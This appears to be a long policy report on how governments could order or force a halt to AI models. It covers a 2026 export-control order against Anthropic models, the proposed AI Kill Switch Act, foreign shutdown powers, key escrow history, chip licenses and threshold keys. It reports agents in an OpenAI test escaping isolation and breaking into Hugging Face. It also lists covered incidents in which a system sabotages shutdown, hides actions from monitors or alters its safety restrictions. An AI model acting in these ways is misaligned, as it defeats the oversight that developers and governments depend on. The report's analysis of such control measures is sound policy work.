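- **Dangerous outputs** might count as technology if they help someone develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. To ban every other answer as well, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters do not work.
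- **Access to the running model** is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

The order covered access to the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a license. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. The essay also questions whether a model is "released" to someone who only sends it prompts, because that person never sees its weights or source code. Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its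 answers. But Commerce's rules do not treat sharing a program's compiled code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer sued over the order on similar grounds on June 23.

The choice of law also deprived the government of some of the advantages an agency is supposed to have. An "is informed" letter goes to one company, so it did nothing about other models with similar abilities. An official told Axios that those models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. Nobody publicly defined that level, so other developers could not tell what would reach it.

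### Requests without an order

An agency can often get what it wants without issuing an order. While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request was based on voluntary agreements, which the company first signed in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. The model was still on hold on July 3, and OpenAI released it about a week later.

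This was a delay rather than a revocation because GPT-5.6 was not yet in public use, but officials could make the same request about a model already in use. OpenAI's decision also may not have been fully voluntary, since a rival had just lost its two best products in one evening. A person familiar with the June order described its effect to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to defy the White House.

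In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Those safeguards limit what the models will do for users, so the request may have led to a mild form of revocation.

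Requests are quick, can keep sensitive information out of public view, and let the developer suggest a narrower measure than officials had in mind. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and its customers may never learn why a feature disappeared. A government that relies on requests can also avoid ever stating the standard it applies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A statute could openly give an agency the power to revoke an AI capability. On July 23, 2026, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, proposed such a statute, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). The bill would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, to order a model slowed or stopped.

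The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a new company could release a dangerous model in January and stay outside the law until the following year. The Secretary could close this gap when the department updates both definitions, which the bill requires every year.

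An order is possible only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
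- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would then consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent to order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the department would also have to consider intermediate steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure too.

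The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit or inspection and report the order to Congress. A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued.

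Penalties reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. The largest developers might afford the fines more easily, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

The Secretary's power is narrower than the bill's supporters suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". If intelligence agencies learned that a terrorist group was about to use a model in an attack, the Secretary could not order the model stopped on that ground alone. The bill therefore gives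 up much of the benefit of secret intelligence, which is most valuable before the harm occurs.

The concealment and loss-of-control provisions, however, require no minimum harm. The Secretary could issue an order if a single agent hid one action from its monitor during ordinary work, and only the proportionality requirement would limit the Secretary's response. The bill therefore permits orders much more readily when a model misbehaves than when people misuse one. It would probably not have authorized the June order, because that order concerned what people could get Fable 5 to do, and because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in a test.

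The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for returning a model to service. Under the bill, Anthropic could have appealed in June, but it would have had no clearer idea of how to get its models back into service.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. By late October, PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed twelve cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors have been arguing over how far it should override state law.

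### The exclusion for tests

The bill may not cover the incident most closely associated with it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of hacking ability. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) and other news reports linked the bill to this disclosure. But Lieu's office has posted a draft dated July 13, eight days earlier, so the breach can explain the attention the bill received but not its original wording.

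That wording excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI could argue that no covered incident occurred. The department would have a good answer, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", the agents had left theirs for the open internet, and nobody was running a test on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that it covers a test that has escaped control.

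It is also unclear whether the company qualifies, because the model is unreleased. The model itself can be covered, since a system qualifies by its computing cost alone. But a company qualifies only if it offers "such technology" to third parties, and that phrase could mean any covered model or only the one involved in the incident.

There is a good reason to exclude tests. Developers provoke concealment and sabotage in the laboratory to study them. If every such finding could lead to a shutdown order, developers would have a reason to look less hard for these behaviors. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face breach by adding that an effect outside the test environment does not count as part of the test.

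Even with that change, the department might have learned of the breach too late to help. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Under the bill, OpenAI would then have had another 15 days to report it, and a delay that long limits the usefulness of emergency orders.

### Powers already in force elsewhere

The European Union already has a broader power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request amounts to an order, because a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026,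 too late to use it in the June episode.

Unlike the American bill, Article 93 lets the Commission act on a well-founded concern about risk, without waiting for an incident, and lets it begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This process suits a dangerous ability that testers discover over several months better than an attack in progress, because the article sets no emergency timetable.

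Korea and Vietnam have powers that are closer to an emergency brake. Perez notes that Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows an "emergency shutdown", in which a central government agency can ask a provider to shut down its service to prevent urgent danger to life or limb. The provider must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Under Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw a system when a serious incident occurs, and the authorities may demand its suspension or withdrawal if necessary. Vietnam's power, like the American bill's, applies once there has been an incident, whereas Korea's can be used beforehand, though only to prevent physical danger.

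### Standards and expertise

Critics of the June order mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they object to how it did so, above all to the lack of a published standard. Klaassen and Frazier's article on kill switches calls it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Krikorian complains that the administration published no threshold or technical finding, and told its own testing unit to stop publishing while Anthropic carried out the order. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

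An agency can reply that publishing intelligence would warn the people it is watching, and that a fixed list of triggers would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. These are good reasons to keep some evidence secret and to leave officials some discretion, but they don't justify hiding the test that the evidence must meet.

Anthropic is drafting what may become such a test, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. The June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on effort, because by Anthropic's own account the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.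 With such a scale, both sides would have argued about the same questions, though it would not have settled the dispute. If an agency adopts one, it should set the thresholds itself, because the companies that helped write the scale would also be subject to it.

An agency also needs enough expertise to judge what companies tell it. In June, the warning reached the Treasury Secretary because Jassy happened to have a call scheduled with the White House. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that the country needs "a technically capable government agency" that engages closely with developers. She wants evaluators to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because a check just before release is likely to be rushed. An agency that already knew a model well would rely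 less on warnings from competitors or investors.

### Narrower remedies

Maldonado argues that the government should have handled the jailbreak like any other software flaw, by describing it to Anthropic in confidence, setting a deadline for the repair, and escalating only if the repair failed. Even then, it could have blocked the particular behavior or limited access to vetted users before ordering a shutdown. Maldonado's best evidence is the settlement, which restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations first and so showed that a narrower option existed.

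The administration says that it did ask first and that Anthropic dismissed the problem. Anthropic denies this, and 90 minutes was in any case very little time to repair a safeguard. Any repair period also leaves the flaw open. That is acceptable for a narrow jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm, but not when attackers are already using one against a power grid. Maldonado allows for this with an exception for credible risks of catastrophe, but someone must still decide quickly, on incomplete evidence, whether the exception applies.

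An agency also cannot order a narrower remedy unless the developer already has the means to carry it out. The most useful part of the AI Kill Switch Act may therefore be the duty to build the tools for partial restrictions before anyone needs them.

### The cost to defenders

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 80 security leaders signed in the first few days, and nearly 150 had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order mainly hurt the people trying to prevent cyberattacks, because it took a tool from them while attackers could find comparable abilities elsewhere.

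Krikorian, whose company makes the Firefox browser, illustrates what was at stake with the 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested that early version and one alternative, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a simulated cyberattack with many steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and the early Mythos in three. Two Chinese companies also released strong coding models around the time of the order, with weights that anyone could download. Krikorian does not claim that the alternatives were equally good, because ten attempts are too few to rank two models and the early Mythos was not the version that the government stopped.

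The defenders' complaint is strongest about Mythos 5, because only vetted partners had it and they used it to protect their own systems. It is weaker about Fable 5, which was open to the public and would have helped attackers as much as defenders if its safeguards failed. Finding bugs also no longer seems to be the main difficulty. By Krikorian's figures, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by late May, and the projects had patched only 97. With that backlog, defenders could probably have managed for a few weeks without a tool for finding more, though they would have missed its help in writing repairs.

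An agency can avoid much of this harm by exempting vetted defenders from an emergency order, as the government eventually did on June 26. Attackers may try to break into an exempted account, but monitoring a hundred known organizations for a few weeks is easier than regaining the trust of every security team that has learned to keep a backup model from another country.

### A target for attackers

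Attackers may also try to exploit the power to stop a model. A forged order could take an AI system away from hospitals or security teams in the middle of an attack. This danger is modest as long as the agency only gives orders and developers carry them out. Developers of hosted models can already switch them off, so the law would not create that ability, and their staff can check that an order is genuine before obeying it.

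Provoking a genuine order may be easier than forging one. A hostile government or a competitor could stage an alarming jailbreak and report it to the right official. An agency is vulnerable to this if it acts within a day on a demonstration it has barely examined. It can protect itself by repeating the demonstration on other models before giving the order. The developer's staff provide a second check, because they know the model and can object. That check would disappear if officials could stop the model themselves.

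## The government holds the key itself

Under this arrangement, a government, or an agent it appoints, can stop a model without the developer's help. For a hosted model, officials might control the servers remotely, hold a cryptographic key needed to load the weights, or issue a license that the chips need to run.

A government would want such a key mainly because a company may refuse an order, delay it or be unable to carry it out. A company may refuse because it thinks the order is unlawful or expects a fine to cost less than a shutdown, and a foreign company may be beyond the reach of the courts that would enforce it. Delay is more likely. In June, Anthropic's models went offline about nine hours after the government's demand, which would be a long time if someone were already using a model in an attack.

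A company may also lose control of its own systems. Perez recounts that OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another during the July test, but about 1,200 of them organized themselves and 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. A government key would not have helped at first, because officials did not know whose agents they were either. It would help if the source were known but the developer could no longer shut it down, for instance because intruders had locked out its engineers.

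Holding the key would let the government shut off a capability faster and make the shutoff harder to resist, but no more precise. If officials had held a key to Anthropic's servers in June, they could not have sorted its users by nationality either.

### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s, the US government tried to hold a key to private technology so that it could listen to encrypted telephone calls. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary calls so well that nobody, including the police, could practically eavesdrop on them. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement that would let investigators listen in. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the devices. The government announced the replacement, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Companies could export products that contained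 it, while other strong encryption fell under the same export laws as weapons.

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes how the system worked. Smid managed the program, and Denning reviewed it for the government as an outside expert.

1. In a secure facility, technicians gave each chip an identification number, its own secret key and a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.
2. A computer split the chip's own key into two components. The first was a random number, and the second recorded, bit by bit, how the key differed from it. One component went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. Neither was any use alone.
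3. When two people made an encrypted call, their devices agreed on a temporary session key. Each chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own key, added its identification number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the whole package with the family key. It sent this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, with the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field.
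4. Investigators who tapped the line used the family key to open the access field and read the chip's number. They sent the number to both escrow agents and certified that they had legal authority for the wiretap.
5. Officers from each agent brought their component to the investigators. A special computer combined the two components into the chip's key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

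The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) set the conditions for releasing keys for federal criminal wiretaps, and separate procedures covered intelligence and state wiretaps. Every request had to identify the agency and the people involved, the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, the chip and the decryption computer. A government attorney also had to take part. Investigators could not keep the key after the surveillance ended, and the Justice Department was to check that they had used it lawfully.

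The escrow agents had to release their key components if the certification was in order, without judging whether the wiretap was justified. Both agents also belonged to the executive branch. Splitting the keys between them therefore protected better against a thief or a corrupt official than against an administration determined to misuse the keys. Investigators still needed lawful authority for the wiretap itself.

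### Why Clipper failed

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that users could have Clipper's strong encryption without giving the government access. The access field's checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a randomly generated field had a one in 65,536 chance of passing the receiving chip's check. A user could try random fields on a device at home until one passed. The other person's chip would then accept the message, but investigators who opened the field would find no usable session key.

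Denning and Smid replied that the search would take about 42 minutes, which is too long for a live call, and that AT&T's telephone device offered no way to test fields. They conceded that the method might work for email, but expected later versions of the card Blaze tested to pause or lock after too many failed attempts. NIST (1994) maintained that the technology still met its basic objective. These were reasonable answers about the particular flaw, but Blaze had exposed a weakness of any key to hardware that someone else possesses. Although the government held both halves of the key, a user could make them worthless by changing what the device sent.

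Blaze thinks that Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. The database of keys was an attractive target for thieves. The scheme also required special hardware while software encryption was becoming almost free, and only AT&T ever made a full product with it. Because the standard was voluntary, criminals could use something else. By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed its export rules, which had been its main way of pressing companies to adopt escrow.

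Investigators managed without a government-held key to encrypted messages. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never kept them from the evidence, probably because they could usually get the messages from a computer at one end. The figures predate the spread of strong encryption on phones and in messaging apps, so they do not settle the later debate. They are still a reason to ask what else a government could do before it demands a key. To stop a hosted model, it could turn to the developer, the cloud company or the electricity supplier.

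### Testing the objections on a revocation key

Two largely overlapping groups of computer scientists argued against government keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argued that any system that gives governments quick and secret access to encrypted data will be less secure and more expensive, whatever its design. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) renewed the argument in *Keys Under Doormats* after the head of the FBI and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted phones and messages. Both papers are about decryption keys, and a revocation key does a different kind of damage if the wrong person gets it.

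A thief with a decryption key can read private messages, often without anyone noticing, and nobody can make those messages secret again. If someone steals a revocation key and shuts a service down, the developer notices immediately and can restore the service after replacing the key, provided that the design allows for a replacement. The 1997 report similarly contrasts a key that certifies people's identities with one that recovers their data. The direct damage from a stolen certifying key is forged certificates, whereas a stolen recovery key may expose the secrets of every user who relied on it. A revocation key resembles the certifying key because it proves that a command is genuine and doesn't decrypt anyone's data.

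An attacker could still do serious harm with a well-timed shutdown. The objection that government keys create a concentrated target therefore applies fully here, because a hostile state would gain a great deal from a single key that could stop several leading models.

Attackers have exploited such mechanisms before. In 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful wiretapping function of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen in on 100 senior members of the Greek government for ten months. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over a decade. A revocation key would face the same threats from outsiders and corrupt staff, though its misuse would be much harder to hide.

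The objection to standing access to content is much weaker when applied to a revocation key. A decryption scheme has to preserve some means of reading old messages, which defeats the modern practice of discarding each session key after use. It also has to work without the owner's knowledge, which removes the person most likely to notice abuse. A revocation key does not have to do either. Officials may still want to see what users are asking a model before they decide to stop it, but they can seek that evidence through a separate legal process.

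The strength of the objection about complexity depends on what the key controls. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues expected a recovery system to serve thousands of products and more than 17,000 American law-enforcement agencies. Staff would have had two hours to check the requester's identity, the court order, the target and the time limit. A key to the servers of a few frontier developers would have one or two authorized users and might go unused for years. A key to every advanced AI chip would involve a vast number of devices in many countries, so the objection would apply again. Small systems can also fail. The NSA found security problems in every wiretap-ready telephone switch that companies submitted for testing.

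Speed conflicts with security in both cases. Engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) points out that investigators' demand for rapid access makes this impractical. An emergency revocation is at least as urgent as a wiretap but much rarer, so a government could keep a small team on call for it.

The objection that other states will demand the same power is stronger for stopping a model than for decrypting messages. The 2015 group asked whether German or French organizations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data, and whether China would insist on a key of its own. Giving five governments decryption keys exposes a message to all five, whereas giving each of them the power to stop a model lets any one of them end access for every user. Limiting each government to servers on its own territory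 would reduce this risk, but users in a country without such servers would still depend on a foreign government's restraint.

### The law-enforcement reply

Law-enforcement officials reply that the critics compare government access with perfect security, which no product has. William Barr, then US attorney general, argued in 2019 that lawful access should be judged by how much risk it adds to the risks already present. He would have accepted a drop in consumer protection from 99.5 to 99 percent if it let investigators keep 80 percent of the access they wanted rather than none. Lin (2019), in *William Barr Says One New and Important Thing*, welcomed the admission that access weakens security, but observed that most technical experts would dispute Barr's estimate of how much.

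Barr's comparison is the right one for revocation, and its result differs between servers and chips. A government key to a hosted model would only give a second party an ability the developer already has, but adding one to a chip that nobody can now disable remotely would create a new weakness.

Levy and Robinson, who were technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wanted investigators to have access to encrypted services but opposed government-held keys. Their paper *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018) called a global key under government control "catastrophically dumb". They proposed that the company carry out each lawful request, with a real person involved, partly because this limits how often a government can use the power.

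The same reasoning applies to revocation. If a company is willing and able to obey, an order achieves the same result as a key without giving the government a new secret to protect. The case for a government key is stronger when there is no such company, for instance when smugglers have taken AI chips abroad.

### Chips that need a license

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 paper by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposed extending export controls beyond the sale by requiring each exported chip to have an operating license linked to the terms of its export license. It suggested starting with an update to the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, for exports to places where diversion is likely.

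*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a license as a cryptographic key that would unlock a fixed amount of computation. After doing that much work, the chip would shut down or slow until its operator obtained another license.

Under this arrangement, called renewable authorization, a chip stops unless the government renews its license. Disconnecting the chip from the internet therefore gains the owner nothing beyond the work already licensed. An ordinary chip runs until someone stops it, so an owner who expects a stop command can disconnect it and carry on.

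*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that some existing chips could support within a year. The chips need three fairly common features:

- Firmware verification, so that the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has approved.
- Rollback protection, so that the owner cannot reinstall an older version without the license check.
- Secure memory that survives a loss of power, so that the chip can keep a record of used licenses.

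Because the manufacturer approves the firmware, it could release a version that ignores licenses. Anyone who stole its signing key could do the same. A government using this design would still depend on the chip maker, even if officials issued every license.

The owner also physically possesses the chip, as Clipper's users did. The 2024 design could be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips, each with thousands of independent security blocks, so that defeating one block would not unlock the chip. How much protection is enough depends on the owner, because a well-known American cloud company has more to lose from tampering than a smuggler does.

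These licenses are a blunt way to revoke an AI capability. Data centers use the same type of chip to run chatbots, scientific simulations and dangerous models, and a license that only measures the amount of computation cannot distinguish between these uses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a more selective device, a separate processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They see its main use in international agreements, where rival states need to check each other's compliance. In principle, such a processor could block one kind of computation and allow the rest, but the developer could still filter a single ability of a model, such as help with pathogens, much more easily.

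### From licenses to a pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same technology to stop AI development. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine chip licenses with a registry of chips, export controls and limits on production to prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The paper acknowledges that the political will and some of the technology are missing.

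Limiting training does little about a model already in use, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore treat restrictions on training and on use as separate capacities, and note that governments would have to concentrate on use once a dangerous model exists. They found no technological hurdles to data-center controls, including kill switches for chips, but rated the readiness of controls built into the chips "low", meaning that these lacked even working prototypes. A government that wanted its own switch soon would therefore do better to install it in known data centers, although it could not then shut off chips in secret ones.

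Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes built-in switches altogether. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about suspected backdoors in its products, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and an opening for attackers. He cited Clipper as the precedent. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, because foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government can disable, but its security argument could still be right. Losing those customers would also be a problem for the policy, because a license gives the government no influence over a customer who has switched to Chinese chips.

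Some chip security features benefit the chip's owner. CNAS (2024), a later report on hardware mechanisms, gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which helps deter theft by ensuring that a phone or laptop runs only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Owners have much less reason to want a switch that a government can use against them, so a government would probably have to require it by law or offer something in return, such as permission to buy chips that export rules would otherwise bar them from buying.

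The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, originally required exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips but not switch them off. Perez proposes filling the gap in the law on halting AI through its infrastructure with emergency authority to order such a halt. The companies that run the infrastructure would still control the shutdown.

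### If the renewing body fails

Renewable authorization protects against a government reacting too late, but it makes every user depend on the government to keep functioning. A lapse in funding, a cyberattack or a software fault at the licensing office could stop chips without anyone deciding to. The effects of a failure, a theft or an abuse depend on whether chips run or stop by default.

| Event | If the chip runs until it receives a stop command | If the chip runs only on a renewed license |
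|---|---|---|
| The government's office stops working | The chip keeps running, and officials cannot stop it | The chip stops when its license runs out |
| The owner disconnects the chip | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when its license runs out |
| Someone steals the government's key | The thief can shut services down | The thief can license chips that the government wants to stop |
| Officials abuse the power | They must issue a command | They only have to withhold a renewal |

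Clipper's designers worried about lost keys as well as stolen ones. Each escrow agent ran a backup storage site, and officers made four copies of every set of components. If all those copies had disappeared, investigators would have lost some wiretaps and callers would have noticed nothing. But if a licensing office lost its signing key and had no backup, every chip that depended on that key would eventually stop working, including those in hospitals and power companies.

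Shorter licenses make revocation faster but accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each license covers 30 days of work at full speed. If the government decides on the second day to revoke a model, the chips can run it for another 28 days, or for 56 days at half speed. With one-day licenses, chips at full speed would stop within a day, but a two-day fault at the licensing office would also stop every chip that relied on it. Even one day is longer than the nine hours Anthropic took in June. Renewable authorization is therefore better suited to stopping an owner who has ignored an order than to serving as the first response in an emergency.

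A government could soften the effects of a failure, but each remedy weakens revocation. Chips could slow down instead of stopping, which would keep essential services running, but also a dangerous model. Hospitals could store spare licenses, which someone might steal or divert. The office could renew licenses automatically unless an official objected, but then the system would keep running if nobody acted, as it does today.

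Withholding a renewal may also be harder to challenge than an order. An agency that wants to punish a company can blame a backlog, and the company then has no decision to appeal. Congress could require the agency to explain any refusal in writing by a fixed date, and could extend the old license until then. The extension would protect companies from quiet pressure, but the agency would need an exception for emergencies.

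The government could also authorize several independent bodies to renew licenses, so that the failure of one would not stop the chips. But if any one of them could renew a license alone, revocation would require all of them to refuse.

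## Several parties must agree: threshold keys and two-person rules

Several independent bodies could share the power to revoke a capability under a threshold scheme, in which any *k* of the *n* holders can act together. The main argument for this is that no single holder can abuse the power, and nobody gains anything by coercing only one of them.

If five bodies had shared the power in June 2026 and any three could use it, the Commerce Department would have had to convince two others, perhaps an independent evaluator and a representative of the users, before Anthropic's models went offline. A developer worried about its revenue could not have prevented a stop that three other bodies voted for. The rule limits both wrongful revocation and failure to revoke, whereas a sole holder tends to err toward its own interest.

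A threshold also works better than a rule of unanimity when accidents happen. If three of five holders must agree, two can lose their keys or fail to answer the phone and the rest can still act. Two corrupt holders also cannot stop anything by themselves.

### How to share a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a problem in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open together but five cannot. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir proposed an algebraic method instead.

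The simplest version works because two points determine a straight line but one does not. Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any two of five holders should be able to recover it. Real keys are much larger numbers, but the method is the same.

1. A dealer picks a random number, say 5, and uses it as the slope of the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0.
2. The dealer calculates the height at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 12, 17, 22, 27 and 32, and keeps only the remainder after dividing each by 11. The five holders receive 1, 6, 0, 5 and 10 as their shares.
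3. When holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they see that the line rises from 1 to 6, so its slope is 5. One step back from holder 1's point, the height is 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 7 when only remainders after division by 11 count.

Holder 2 knows only that the line has height 6 at *x* = 2. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that point and gives that secret, so all eleven remain equally likely. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

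To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. To require *k* holders, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random.

Shamir's method also lets the dealer replace all the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve through the same secret. A thief who stole one share before the change and another after it cannot combine them. The dealer can also give some holders more shares than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company check takes three shares. Each executive holds one, each vice-president two, and the president three, so any three executives can sign, or a vice-president and one executive, or the president alone.

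The value of *k* also determines how many holders it takes to block an action. If three of five must agree, three refusals block it. Shamir warns that if every member has a veto, any one of them can paralyze the group.

### Using a key that nobody assembles

The company in Shamir's example signs its checks with a device that reads three cards, rebuilds the full key, signs, and then destroys its copy. Anyone who has tampered with the device can steal the key before the device destroys it, and can sign checks without the cardholders from then on.

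Threshold signatures remove this weakness because the holders sign without ever rebuilding the key. In the example above, the key equals twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share, since 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose signing a stop command means multiplying the key by 3. Holder 1 multiplies 1 by 3 and sends 3. Holder 2 multiplies 6 by 3 and sends 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. The device then computes 2 × 3 − 7 = −1, or 10. Multiplying the key itself by 3 gives the same result, since 21 also leaves a remainder of 10.

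The device has produced the right signature without handling the key. But in this toy version, the device could divide each holder's contribution by 3 to recover the share, so real schemes use a form of multiplication that nobody can feasibly reverse. The holders can also create their shares jointly at the start, so that not even a dealer knows the key.

A simpler approach is to give each holder a separate key and count the valid signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this for commands that govern halts of AI agents. In one test, an attacker with one genuine key forged a second signature. In another, the attacker tried to count the same key twice. The system rejected all 1,000 attempts of each kind.

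Those results show that the software counts correctly, but they are little evidence of whether the holders are independent. Two keys held by employees who take orders from the same manager would also pass the check. One advantage of separate signatures for a public power is that they record who voted, whereas a threshold signature normally looks the same whichever holders contributed.

### Two officers and two votes

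The best-known two-person rule protects US nuclear missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the crew of an underground launch center would have fired Minuteman missiles. Only the president could authorize a launch. When the coded order arrived, two officers would check that it was authentic, open a safe and take one launch key each. They had to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both.

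Launching the current Minuteman III missile takes "launch votes" from two crews, and each crew casts one by turning its keys, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. An airborne command post can also launch the missiles if the crews on the ground cannot.

The crews also need codes from the NSA and US Strategic Command to enable a missile before they can launch it. Similarly, permissive action links are locks inside nuclear weapons that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. These locks separate authority from capacity, because the soldiers who guard the weapon cannot use it until someone with authority releases the code.

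Five launch centers share each squadron of 50 missiles, and every center can command all of them. Wiese confirms that if one center tries to inhibit an authorized launch, several others can override it. A lone dissenting crew could therefore at most delay the launch, and Wiese does not say for how long.

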